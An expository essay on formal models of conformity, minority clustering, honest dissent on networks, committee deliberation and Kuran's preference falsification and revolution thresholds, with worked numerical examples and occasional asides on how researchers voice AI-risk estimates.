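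| Links inside a group are | κ = 0.004 | κ = 0.012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| as likely as links between groups | 89.9% | 60.8% |
| twice as likely | 79.7% | 51.5% |
| eight times as likely | 60% | 38.2% |

The κ values are small, but so is the difference between the actions' success rates, 50% and 49.9%. The damage comes from clustering and conformity together, since without conformity pressure, clustering made no appreciable difference to how often the network got the answer right and helped it get there faster.

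Distrust between the groups makes the problem worse. At κ = 0.004, the most clustered networks succeeded in only 45% of runs when people also gave the other group's data a tenth of its proper weight. Success rose slightly, from 60% to 63%, when people instead gave more weight to neighbours whose past choices matched what they themselves would have chosen without the pressure. Fazelpour and Rubin suggest that someone who privately disagrees with her own group can then learn from outsiders who agree with her.

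In these simulations everyone starts with random beliefs, so no group has an established view to defend.

### A minority facing a settled majority

Heydari Fard's *Challenging the Consensus* (2025) begins at a later stage, when the majority has already agreed on an answer and a minority arrives with a better one. Her historical example is Lady Mary Wortley Montagu and the aristocratic women she won over to variolation.

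The model has 40 people on a grid whose edges wrap around, so each person has exactly four neighbours. An answer is a list of ten yes-or-no choices, which makes 1,024 possible answers, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1. How much one choice helps depends on some of the others, so a person can get stuck on an answer that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. The majority, 32 people, starts on one such answer, which scores 0.290. The minority of eight starts on another, which scores 0.619 and isn't the best possible either.

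In each round, a person first looks at her four neighbours and copies any of them who has a higher total than she does. If nobody does, she changes one of her ten choices at random and keeps the change if it helps. Half of a person's total is her answer's score, and the other half is conformity, measured as the share of her neighbours who belong to her group and hold the same answer (κ = 0.5).

That κ is far higher than any in Fazelpour and Steel's conformity results, but the gap between the two answers is also much larger, 0.329 compared with 0.01. Relative to that gap, the pressure is about the same as κ = 0.03 in their model. Values of κ from different papers mean little unless they are compared with the size of the difference people are trying to detect.

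Heydari Fard ran 10,000 simulations in which a minority started with the better answer. When the minority formed a cluster, everyone ended up with that answer in 88% of runs. When she scattered its members at random among the majority, everyone ended up with it in only 25% of runs, and the minority gave it up in the other 75%.

| Person | Neighbours who share her answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
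| Minority member, scattered | 0 of 4 | 0.31 |
| Majority member next to her | 3 of 4 | 0.52 |
| Minority member at the edge of a cluster | 3 of 4 | 0.68 |
| Minority member in the middle of a cluster | 4 of 4 | 0.81 |
| Majority member far from any minority member | 4 of 4 | 0.65 |

A minority member scattered among the majority has the better answer but a lower total, so she copies a neighbour. At the edge of a cluster, a minority member and the majority member facing her each have three neighbours on their side. The social halves of their totals are therefore equal, and the one with the better answer has the higher total. The same thing happens at the border between A and B in Weatherall and O'Connor's cycle.

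Heydari Fard then changed the conditions one at a time.

- **Size.** A scattered minority of 10% almost never won. A clustered one usually did, and the average final score moved from the worse answer's to the better one's. By 30% clustering mattered less, since a scattered minority then won fairly often.
- **Conformity.** Without it, a scattered minority had a reasonable chance, so there was little for clustering to fix.
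- **Distrust.** She varied the chance that a person would copy a better answer from the other group between 10% and 100%, and it made little difference. Presumably a low chance mostly causes delay, because the better answer is still there to copy in the next round.
- **Agreement inside the minority.** When its members started with different answers, clustering did little for them. The neighbours of each member then held other answers and gave her no support.
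- **Timing.** When the majority was still searching, clustering had a negligible effect.

Clustering also made the whole population take considerably longer to agree.

Some psychologists recommend "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers with opposing views work together on a study, and some American states have passed or considered laws requiring ideological diversity in universities. Heydari Fard argues that where one side is small and the other has already made up its mind, compulsory mixing of this kind may ensure that nothing changes.

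The model favours clusters more than it might because, in the worked examples, a person compares her own total with her neighbour's, which includes the support the neighbour gets from her own friends. Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists instead consider what they themselves would get if they switched. A majority member with one minority neighbour has 0.52 now. If she switched, she would get 0.31 for the answer plus at most 0.13 for matching one neighbour in four, which makes 0.43. She would therefore not switch, and would need two minority neighbours before switching raised her total. Some people do take up an idea because those who hold it seem to be thriving, but it is less clear that scientists choose treatments this way.

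### Why the wrong minority loses

In Heydari Fard's model, clustering helps a minority with the better answer, like Lady Mary, more than it helps one with the worse answer, like flat-earthers. When she gave the minority the answer that scores 0.290 and the majority the one that scores 0.619, the population nearly always settled on the better answer, whether or not the minority clustered. The two numbers at the edge of the cluster swap, so the minority member has 0.52 and the majority member facing her has 0.68, and the cluster shrinks from the outside in. She reports that a minority with the worse answer can hold out longer when the two answers are closer in quality or people care more about conforming, but that the asymmetry never disappears.

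This result depends on people in the model being able to try an answer and learn its exact score, and to see how well their neighbours are doing. The rules use an answer's visible score, not whether it is true, so a bad answer that appeared to score 0.619 would spread from a cluster just as well as a good one. If nobody could see any scores, the two people at the edge would have 0.375 each, and nothing would push the border either way.

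Variolation suits the model because a family could watch a neighbour's child go through it and recover within weeks. Many claims can't be checked this way. Suppose one close group believes there is a 50% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within decades, and another thinks the chance is under 1%. Outsiders can judge only how convincing the arguments sound and how impressive the people seem. Clustering would shelter both groups from the opinion of the wider world, and the asymmetry between right and wrong minorities would not help outsiders tell which group is right. Either group could still make smaller claims that outsiders can check sooner, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year. A good record on those would be some evidence for the larger claim, but weaker evidence than a child's recovery was for variolation.

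The protection also has a drawback for the people inside. A member in the middle of the cluster has a total of 0.81, of which 0.5 comes from being surrounded by people who agree with her. If she found a perfect answer, with a score of 1, her total would be only 0.5 while she held it alone, so she would do better to keep the group's answer. The rule that lets the cluster resist the majority's mistake would therefore also make it resist a member who had found something better. She can't keep the better answer privately, because each person in the model holds one answer and everybody can see it. In Fazelpour and Steel's model, by contrast, a member can doubt the group's view but go along with it.

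In the two-clique network, having few links between the cliques protects the one that does B from the other's mistake, but also keeps the other from correcting it.

In Heydari Fard's grid, the better answer usually spreads beyond the like-minded group. One reason is that conformity pressure is weaker relative to the better option's advantage than in the two-clique network. By Weatherall and O'Connor's method, a majority member of the grid with one minority neighbour would need to see an advantage of 0.5, about one and a half times the true one, to go against most neighbours. In the two-clique network at k = 0.1, the doctor who links the cliques needs to see 0.6, twelve times the true advantage.

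The number of contacts probably matters too. A cluster of eight on the grid touches several majority members, who can change their minds at about the same time and then support each other. The linking doctor would be on her own, with four colleagues still doing A. Neither paper tests the other's rule on its own network, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from the network's shape and how much from the way people compare themselves with their neighbours.

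## Models in which people hear opinions but not the evidence

In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, doctors see every result their neighbours get, and in Heydari Fard's, people on a grid can see how well each answer scores. In ordinary life, people often have much less information. A colleague might say she thinks a drug works, or that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, without going through everything she has read. Her listeners have to decide how much weight to give her opinion, and whether she would have said the same thing in different company.

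### Everyone adopts the majority view

Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, studied a very simple version with two possible beliefs, one of them true. At the start, each person gets one private signal, which points to the true belief with some fixed probability, and announces the belief it favours. After that, no more evidence arrives, and everyone repeatedly adopts whichever belief most of their neighbours state.

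Suppose three friends are each independently right with probability 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, so a friend who adopts its view does better than she would alone, whether she does so because she trusts the others or because she wants them to like her. With five people the majority is right with probability 0.837, and with nine, 0.901. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

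Conforming makes people less accurate if the first opinions are poor. If each friend is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352. For a similar reason, Weatherall and O'Connor doubt that Zollman's benefit applies to handwashing or variolation, where a good new practice arrives and some people are sceptical of it from the start.

The friends also need separate sources of information. If all three got their opinions from the same newspaper article, they are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is right with probability 0.7, the same as one friend. People who know more than the rest can become less accurate by conforming. If an expert who is right with probability 0.9 joins two friends who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.792, so conforming makes the friends more accurate and the expert less accurate.

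How well the group does also depends on who hears whom. Take nine people who are each right with probability 0.7. In a complete network, everyone hears all nine opinions and immediately adopts the majority view. In a cycle, each person hears only her two neighbours. If she keeps her own view when they disagree with each other, then after one round she holds the majority view among three people and is right with probability 0.784. Further rounds do little, because two neighbours who agree never change their minds, since each has at least one neighbour on her side. The cycle can therefore stay divided permanently.

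According to Zollman's 2025 survey, groups that follow this rule often settle with mixed views, especially when they have few links. If people instead hold numerical opinions and average them with their neighbours', almost any connected group ends up with a single shared number. Under both rules, people count the same opinions many times because they respond to their neighbours in every round, and they give too much weight to people with many links. When everyone is equally reliable, the majority is therefore most likely to be right in a network where everyone has the same number of links, such as a cycle or a complete network. When reliability varies, it's better for the more reliable people to have more links.

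Real people behave a bit like this. The survey describes two experiments in which many subjects followed the majority rule rather than working out what each opinion implied, particularly when they knew little about the network they were in. In two other experiments, the group's estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the people with the most connections.

Zollman concluded that conformity makes people more reliable in some settings, and that some ways of reducing it don't help even where it does harm. But in all the settings where it helps, the benefit depends on people giving their honest opinions at the start. If the second and third friends had repeated what the first one said, the majority would have been right with probability 0.7, because the other two signals would have gone unused.

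### Choosing between honesty and agreement

Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, built a model in which the wish to agree with others can affect what people say from the beginning. Their example is Roman citizens discussing whether Caesar or Pompeia is the better candidate for office. Some citizens always say what they think, some care only about agreeing with their friends, and most are somewhere in between.

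In each turn, a randomly chosen person receives a new piece of private evidence about whether a claim is true. She combines it with what everyone's past statements suggest, then publicly declares the claim true or false. Everybody hears her and updates their beliefs. The network affects only whose agreement she cares about, so unlike in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, she can hear from people she has no wish to please. Nobody ever finds out whether a declaration was correct.

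Let P be the probability she privately assigns to the claim, and N the share of her neighbours who currently declare it true. Her truth weight, α, runs from 0 to 1, and her conformity weight is the remainder, 1 − α. She expects these payoffs:

- from declaring the claim true: αP + (1 − α)N
- from declaring it false: α(1 − P) + (1 − α)(1 − N)

She declares it true if the first payoff is larger. Subtracting the second from the first gives

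α(2P − 1) + (1 − α)(2N − 1) > 0.

The first term is positive if she thinks the claim is more likely true than false. The second is positive if more than half of her neighbours affirm it. When the two terms have opposite signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines whether she affirms the claim.

Suppose she thinks the claim is 80% likely, and all of her neighbours deny it. Then P = 0.8 and N = 0, and the condition becomes 0.6α − (1 − α) > 0, so she affirms the claim only if α is above 0.625. If her neighbours are evenly split, the second term is zero, and she says what she thinks at any α above zero, even if she cares far more about fitting in than about the truth.

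The table gives the truth weight a person with eight neighbours needs before she will affirm a claim she believes.

| Her belief in the claim | None of the 8 affirm it | 2 affirm it | 3 affirm it | 4 affirm it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.56 | anything above 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.29 | anything above 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.22 | anything above 0 |

Her own confidence helps only up to a point. If α is one half or less, she'll never contradict neighbours who all agree, even if she is almost certain they're wrong. Having two or three allies makes much more difference to her than moving from 80% to 95% confidence.

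The same pressure makes people affirm things they doubt. If someone gives the claim a 20% chance and all her neighbours affirm it, then P = 0.2 and N = 1. The condition becomes −0.6α + (1 − α) > 0, so she affirms the claim if α is less than 0.625.

### How much to discount agreement

Listeners in this model know that people conform, and they allow for it. They don't know a speaker's truth weight or evidence, but they know what her neighbours have been saying and can work out which combinations of belief and truth weight would have led to her statement.

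How far listeners should move depends on how much truth weights vary from person to person. Suppose the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the listeners start at 50%. Suppose also that the evidence is the kind Mohseni and Williams used in their simulations, which usually leaves a speaker with a high private belief if the claim is true and a low one if it is false. (The chance of each belief P is proportional to P if the claim is true and to 1 − P if it is false.) Bayes' rule then gives these figures for a person who affirms the claim.

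| Her neighbours who already affirm it | Chance she affirms it if it's true | Chance she affirms it if it's false | Listeners' new probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A person whose neighbours all affirm the claim will probably affirm it too, whether or not it's true, so listeners learn very little from her. A lone dissenter moves them the most, even more than someone whose neighbours are evenly divided and who is therefore certain to be honest. An honest yes shows only that the speaker puts the claim above 50%, but a lone dissenter must have been confident enough to accept all her neighbours' disapproval. Mohseni and Williams prove in general that a statement is more informative the more of the speaker's neighbours disagree with it.

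However, people rarely dissent alone. In the top row of the table, three quarters of speakers go along with their neighbours and deny a true claim. So before anyone has spoken, listeners should expect to learn most from a person whose neighbours are evenly split. If the claim is true, hearing from her raises their confidence in it from 50% to 62.5% on average, while hearing from someone with unanimous neighbours, on either side, raises it to only about 54%. Mohseni and Williams checked this second finding by computer for several spreads of truth weights and several kinds of evidence, but they didn't prove it in general.

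The discount matters most when many people agree. If ten people affirm the claim one after another, and each has neighbours who all affirm it already, a listener who thinks they are speaking their minds would go from 50% to 95%. A listener who allows for conformity under the assumptions above would reach only 82%, about the same as if she had heard one person affirm the claim while all their neighbours denied it.

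Discounting every agreement this heavily would be a mistake. If the ten people were saying what they believed, 95% was the right answer, and the cautious listener gave good evidence too little weight. The right discount depends on how strong the pressure to conform is, and a listener who only guesses at this could easily use suspected conformity as an excuse to ignore people she already disagreed with.

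A listener also needs to know whose opinion the speaker cares about. Someone who tells a television audience that AI will probably kill everyone is disagreeing with most of the viewers, but if all her friends think the same, she may be conforming to them. A machine learning researcher who says the same thing in a department where everyone dismisses the idea would count as a dissenter, and so would a member of an AI safety group who tells friends with very high estimates that the risk is tiny. The model also leaves out people who enjoy standing out or get attention for it, and their dissent should count for less than it does in the table.

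Real listeners don't seem to be very good at this. In one cascade experiment that Zollman describes in his survey, people did not realize that they should ignore later speakers, who were only following earlier ones. In another, people failed to discount information they had already heard. People in those experiments were mostly trying to get the answer right rather than to please anybody. The listener's task is similar when speakers want to fit in, and if anything it's harder, because she also has to guess how much each speaker wants to.

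### Why the star does worst

Mohseni and Williams simulated groups of 2 to 20 people. They tried complete networks, cycles, stars, random networks, and regular networks in which everyone is linked to half the group. They also varied whether people's initial declarations were all right, all wrong, or evenly split, and how likely everyone initially thought the true claim was (25%, 50%, or 75%). For each combination, they ran 10,000 simulations of 100 turns.

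The cycle network did best at getting people to believe and declare the truth, and the star network did worst. In between, the regular network usually did better than the random one, which usually did better than the complete one.

The shape of the network affects how often people have neighbours who disagree with each other, and so how often they feel free to be honest. Without conformity, the shape would make no difference, because everyone here hears every statement in every network. This differs from the Zollman effect, in which sparse networks slow the spread of unlucky results.

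In a ten-person star, nine people have only the centre as a neighbour, so they always feel the full pressure to agree with it, however divided the group is. Suppose nine people deny a true claim and one affirms it. In a cycle, each of the dissenter's two neighbours has one neighbour who affirms the claim and one who denies it, so both can say what they think. In a complete network, each of the nine sees one dissenter among nine neighbours, which reduces the pressure only slightly. Someone who gives the claim 80% probability needs a truth weight above 0.565 to join the dissenter, compared with 0.625 if there were no dissenter.

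When the group is evenly split, the complete network does best because everyone's neighbours are roughly evenly divided, whereas about half of the people in a cycle have two neighbours who agree with each other. The cycle does better when the group is close to consensus. It presumably does best overall because conformity tends to keep groups close to consensus.

Mohseni and Williams note that real social networks tend to be sparse but centralized, with a few people who have far more links than everyone else. They conjecture that people would speak more honestly if central figures had less influence and there were fewer links overall, as long as everyone stayed connected. But their simulations assume that everyone still hears everyone else. In a real community, cutting social links usually means that people also hear less, and the model doesn't include that effect.

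### Whether the truth wins in the end

Mohseni and Williams also proved that in the long run their groups always reach the truth, whatever the network. First the listeners' shared belief converges on the truth, and later everyone declares it. The proof assumes that the evidence is occasionally strong enough to outweigh any amount of doubt, and that there is a chance of meeting people who care almost entirely about the truth.

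Under those assumptions, every statement carries some information, even when everyone agrees, because the speaker might have been someone who would have objected. Listeners therefore keep learning and can't settle on a false belief. In the urn game, by contrast, no single marble is strong enough evidence to break a cascade.

Declarations follow beliefs after a delay. Once the listeners are permanently above 50%, there will eventually be a run of turns in which every member happens to be honest enough, and to have good enough evidence, to declare the truth. After that nobody leaves the consensus, because a lone dissenter would be persuasive enough to pull the listeners back below 50%, which can no longer happen.

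The result fails without the people who care about truth. Suppose that everyone's α is below one half and everyone begins by denying a true claim. No one will ever contradict unanimous neighbours, so everyone will deny the claim forever. Each new speaker gets fresh private evidence, most of it pointing towards the truth, but would say the same thing whatever that evidence was. Listeners therefore learn nothing from what speakers say, and the shared belief stays where it started.

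Weatherall and O'Connor found lasting error in their own model, and they say this suggests that Mohseni and Williams's long-run result isn't robust across modelling choices. One difference is that Mohseni and Williams's listeners correct for conformity, whereas Weatherall and O'Connor's doctors infer nothing from what their colleagues choose. Another is that in Mohseni and Williams's model new evidence arrives every turn whatever people declare, whereas the doctors learn nothing more about B once they all prescribe A.

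I think the supply of evidence matters more than how well people can infer each other's private views. If the ten doctors who all ended up prescribing A correctly worked out that some of their colleagues privately preferred B, they would gain almost nothing, because everyone's private view rests on the same few results for B plus an initial hunch. People who don't conform are useful in both models, but in one they say what they know, and in the other they produce results that nobody else would.

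Claims about AI risk fall somewhere between the two cases. Some evidence keeps arriving whatever anyone says about the danger, because AI companies release new systems and people see what they can do. But research on a particular danger requires people willing to work on it. If researchers avoid a topic because their colleagues think it's silly, or avoid looking for reassuring evidence because their friends would disapprove, there will be less evidence for anyone to share, and listeners can't make up for that by discounting what people say.

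### Running a meeting so that people say what they think

Committees also hear one opinion after another, and their chairs can change the procedure. In *Improving Deliberations by Reducing Misrepresentation effects*, Imbert, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues (2018) asked which changes would help. They mention Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, who strongly opposed invading Cuba but stayed silent at the cabinet meeting because the group in favour intimidated him.

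In their model, each member of a committee has a fixed private view of a proposal, between 0 and 1, and favours it if that view is above 0.5. Members speak in turn and say only yes, which counts as 0.75, or no, which counts as 0.25. The first speaker says what she thinks. Each later speaker takes a weighted average of her own view and the average of what the others have said, with weight w on the others, and says yes if the result is above 0.5. (Imbert and colleagues write this weight as α, which in Mohseni and Williams's model means the weight on the truth.)

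Here is an invented committee of five with w = 0.5.

| Speaker | Private view | First round | Second round | Third round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.40 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.30 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 0.45 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 0.10 | no | no | no |

Four of the five privately oppose the proposal, so a secret ballot would reject it. In the first round, however, the only supporter speaks first, and the next three also say yes. Speaker 2, for example, averages 0.40 and 0.75, gets 0.575, and says yes. If the chair stopped after that round, the committee would adopt the proposal by four votes to one.

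Speaker 5 dislikes the proposal so much that he says no anyway. His dissent lowers the average that the others hear in the second round, which is enough to make speaker 3 say no, and then speaker 4. The committee now rejects the proposal by three votes to two. In the third round speaker 1 is outnumbered and says no as well. The final vote is unanimous and reaches the same decision as the secret ballot, but speaker 1 still privately supports the proposal.

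Imbert and colleagues call a decision distorted if it differs from what a secret majority vote would have produced. When five members each speak once in random order, this happens in 2% of cases at w = 0.1, 7% at 0.3, 16% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.7. By symmetry, the rate cannot exceed 50%. Larger committees do worse after a single round. At w = 0.5, the rate rises from 13% with three members to 22% with twenty-five.

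They then compared four changes to the procedure.

- **More rounds.** Two or three rounds capture nearly all of the benefit. At w = 0.5, distortion in a committee of five falls by almost two thirds between the first round and the third. It eventually falls to about half its original level with three members and a seventh with twenty-five. If w is above two thirds, extra rounds achieve nothing, because everybody copies the first speaker forever.
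- **Random order.** If people who agree with each other speak one after another, distortion after the first round can be 2.5 times as high as with a random order. The errors also all favour whichever side went first, so a chair could use the order to get the result she wants.
- **A friendlier atmosphere.** Distortion rises steeply when w is between about 0.4 and 0.7, so in that range even a small reduction in pressure helps a lot.
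- **More precise answers.** Letting people say "absolutely" or "rather" as well as yes or no helps when pressure is strong. At w = 0.7, distortion after three rounds falls from 31% to 10%. At w = 0.3, though, it rises from 0.9% to between 3% and 4%.

The last result bears on whether to ask people about AI risk with a yes-or-no question or ask them for a number. Someone in a group that dismisses the risk might be unwilling to say it's serious, but she might say 3% when everyone else says 1%, and the next person can then disagree a little more. If there isn't much pressure to conform, a yes-or-no question may be better, because a small shift towards the group's view can't change most people's answers. Numbers also let people exaggerate on purpose to pull the group towards their side, which the model doesn't include.

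Here too, a speaker is less likely to hide her view if one earlier speaker has voiced it. Suppose w is 0.5 and the fifth speaker privately disagrees with the first four, who were unanimous. She hides her view half the time. If the fourth speaker had dissented, the fifth would hide hers only a quarter of the time.

It is unknown whether any of this would work in real committees, and Imbert and colleagues ask for experiments. They judge the result by whether it matches the members' private majority, not whether it is true, and because private views never change in the model, nobody learns from the discussion. In a group like Zollman's, where each person has some independent evidence, people who listen to each other may have good reasons to adopt the majority view, and a procedure that reduces misstatement shouldn't stop them.

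A secret ballot would remove this kind of distortion from the vote itself, but some committees can't use one, because the public expects members to explain and answer for their decisions. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2024), in *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures*, propose an oral voting procedure that they say almost eliminates the problem. In 2007, the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration adopted a compromise in which members vote secretly, then disclose and explain their votes. Members can't copy votes they haven't seen, but they know their colleagues will see theirs, and the discussion beforehand may have given them a good idea of how the others will vote.

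## Preference falsification: when private and public opinion come apart

Imbert and colleagues could compare a committee's open vote with the secret ballot it might have held. Societies don't hold secret ballots on most questions, so a large gap between private and public opinion can go unnoticed for years. The economist Timur Kuran calls one cause of such gaps preference falsification, misstating what you want because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why revolutions so often come as a surprise.

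Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gives the Iranian revolution as one example. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. The Shah fled in January 1979. Afterwards, writers gave many reasons why his fall had been inevitable.

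### What a person gains by taking a public position

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran divides what people get out of taking a public position into three parts.

- **Intrinsic utility** comes from the outcome itself, such as living under a better government.
- **Reputational utility** comes from how other people treat you because of the position you take.
- **Expressive utility** comes from being true to yourself.

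The 1989 paper includes only reputational and expressive utility, and calls the latter integrity. In a country of millions, one person's stated view has almost no effect on who governs, so Kuran assumes that people ignore intrinsic utility when they decide what to say.

Suppose a person's private position, x, lies between 0, where she wants exactly what the government wants, and 1, where she wants exactly what the opposition wants. Let S be the share of people who publicly support the opposition. She expects these payoffs:

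- from supporting the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- from supporting the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the reputational rewards on each side, which grow with the number of people on that side. N is the reward for integrity, which grows as her public position gets closer to her private one. Kuran doesn't specify the functions any further. For an illustration, let the reputational reward equal the share of people on a side, and let N be twice the number in its brackets. She then supports the opposition if S + 2x > (1 − S) + 2(1 − x), or more simply

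S > 1.5 − 2x.

(This has the same form as Mohseni and Williams's condition for affirming a claim.)

| Private position, x | Support the opposition needs before she joins it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | none |
| 0.7 | more than 10% |
| 0.6 | more than 30% |
| 0.5 | more than 50% |
| 0.3 | more than 90% |
| 0.2 | she never joins |

Someone at 0.6 would rather have the opposition in power, but she publicly backs the government until over 30% of people have turned against it. Someone at 0.3 prefers the government but abandons it once nearly everyone else has. The crowds in a successful revolution therefore include people who privately liked the old regime. Kuran thinks this is one reason new regimes so often persecute their own supporters, since nobody can tell which are sincere.

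Gordon Tullock's earlier theory of revolution also leaves out intrinsic utility but, unlike Kuran's, includes no reward for integrity. Under it, everyone should change sides as soon as doing so benefits them. Kuran points out that the Shah's supporters abandoned him at different times, and that some stayed loyal at great risk even after he had gone.

The same reasoning applies to the AI risk estimates people voice, since one researcher's estimate rarely changes what companies or governments do. A very prominent researcher has more influence and so more reason to care about the effect of what she says.

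### Ten people and one lowered threshold

The right-hand column of the table gives each person's threshold. Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group he would have to see join first. In his best-known example, a hundred people have thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. The first person starts rioting, the second joins him, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person with a threshold of 1% had a threshold of 2% instead, only the first person would riot.

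Kuran uses a smaller example in *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Ten people have these thresholds, in percent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

Person 1 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10%. Persons 2 and 3 would join if it reached 20%. Nobody else joins, and the government seems to have the support of nine people in ten.

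Then person 2 gets angrier, perhaps because an official treats her badly, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10.

| Open opposition | Who joins next | Her threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Person 2 | 10 |
| 20% | Person 3 | 20 |
| 30% | Person 4 | 30 |
| 40% | Person 5 | 40 |
| 50% | Person 6 | 50 |
| 60% | Person 7 | 60 |
| 70% | Person 8 | 70 |
| 80% | Person 9 | 80 |
| 90% | Nobody | |

Nine people now openly oppose the government, and person 2 is the only one whose feelings about it have changed.

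The outcome depends on the exact order of the thresholds and hardly at all on their average. The table below compares the two societies above with two more.

| Thresholds | Average | Open opponents at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 53 | 2 |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 100 | 30 | 1 |

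People in the last society are the most willing to speak, but nobody in it will speak second. So an accurate secret ballot on the government would not be enough to predict what happens next. A forecaster would also need to know how many others must speak before each person will.

The outcome also depends on whether people count themselves. In the University of Rochester's *COU 4*, a page of course notes on mass uprisings, each person works out what share of the group would be taking part if she joined. If Kuran's ten people counted this way, persons 2 and 3 would reach their 20% thresholds at once, and the first society would tip without anyone becoming angrier.

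Fixed thresholds may exaggerate how fragile these outcomes are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make group behaviour more predictable. In the last society, for instance, suppose one of the seven people with a threshold of 20 speaks out by accident. Opposition reaches 20%, the other six join, and then so does the person who needed 60%. If people make such slips now and then, the society will tip sooner or later, whatever person 2's exact threshold. An open letter about AI could have a similar effect, because its signers all speak at once instead of waiting for one another.

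Kuran also proposed a way to measure how close a society is to a sudden shift. The score is the size of the shift that would follow minus the rise in the opposition's expected support needed to start it, both as shares of the largest possible shift. In two of his examples, nobody openly supports the opposition at the start, so an outside observer would see no difference between the two countries. In the first, people would have to expect the opposition to have more than 50% support before a shift began, and the opposition would end up with 80%, which gives a score of 0.3. In the second, they would have to expect only 20%, and the opposition would end up with 100%, which gives 0.8.

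### Guessing thresholds after the event

Nobody can observe a threshold directly, and it is nearly always possible to find a list of thresholds that would have produced whatever happened, whether a revolution or ten quiet years. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complained that writers on the "Twitter revolutions" of the Arab Spring had borrowed the idea of a cascade but lost an important part of it, which is that tiny differences in thresholds can lead to very different outcomes. We can therefore infer little about the people in a revolution from the fact that it happened. Granovetter had already warned against inferring individual dispositions from what a group does.

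Kuran conceded in 1989 that there was "some validity" to the charge that nobody had the data needed to detect hidden preferences. He replied that researchers collect data when a theory gives them a use for it, and that no theory had yet done so. He pointed to the Allensbach Institute in Germany, where researchers were developing surveys to detect changes in private opinion and measure how it differs from public opinion. He also doubted that better data would ever make revolutions fully predictable, because a published forecast of an uprising could set it off or frighten the government into preventing it.

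Timur Kuran also offered an explanation for why past revolutions look predictable. People recall evidence that fits what happened more easily than evidence that doesn't, and they find it hard to believe that a small event can have a large effect. Participants also change their accounts of their own past. After elections, for example, more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did.

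This last point weakens some of Kuran's evidence. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join it. Kuran relies on later accounts that many of them privately resented having to join. But as he admits in a note, former members had an excellent reason to claim such resentment after 1979. Anonymous survey answers from before the revolution would be much better evidence.

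Kuran's evidence for the surprise is stronger than his evidence for its cause. People might have changed their minds quickly rather than revealed what they had thought all along, and Kuran himself says that Khomeini was brilliant at persuading Iranians that an Islamic government would serve them better. If many AI researchers suddenly gave higher estimates of the risk, it would be similarly unclear whether they had hidden those estimates for years or a new system had changed their minds.

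A public act is ambiguous for another reason. Kuran's *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) points out that a man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but not necessarily that he wants a different government.

### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

Some people who hide their views also punish others for voicing the same views. Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy modelled this in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005). The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story about a court that praises the emperor's non-existent clothes. A courtier who can't see the clothes has a reason to scold anyone who admits the same, because scolding makes his own praise look sincere.

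In the model, a few people truly believe in a norm, and everyone else privately but weakly opposes it. The pressure on an opponent is the share of her neighbours who enforce the norm, minus any share who enforce the opposite. If the pressure exceeds the strength of her conviction, she complies. If it exceeds her conviction plus the burden of enforcing, she also enforces the norm on her neighbours.

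Centola and colleagues found that an unpopular norm can take over a network when people see only their immediate neighbours, but not when everyone is linked to everyone else. Adding even a few links between distant parts of the network tends to stop the norm from taking over.

For example, a town of 1,000 might have only two true believers, who always enforce the norm. Everyone else has a conviction of 0.1, so they comply when the pressure on them is above 0.1. Enforcing takes an extra 0.1 of pressure, so they enforce only when it is above 0.2.

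- **Everyone sees everyone.** The pressure on each person is about 2 in 1,000, or 0.002, so nobody complies.
- **People live on a grid, and each has eight neighbours.** The two believers live side by side, so they have four neighbours in common. Each of those four feels a pressure of 2/8, or 0.25, and starts to enforce. There are now six enforcers. Ten more people have at least two enforcers next to them, so the next round brings the total to sixteen, and the norm goes on spreading until it covers the town.
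- **Each person has eight contacts scattered at random.** The two believers will probably have no contacts in common. Each of their contacts feels a pressure of 1/8, or 0.125, which is enough to make her comply but not enough to make her enforce. The norm stops there.

The norm spreads only where neighbourhoods overlap, because it takes more than one enforcer to turn someone else into an enforcer. Nothing in this model favours good norms over bad ones. In Heydari Fard's model, clusters also helped the minority, but mainly when it had the better answer.

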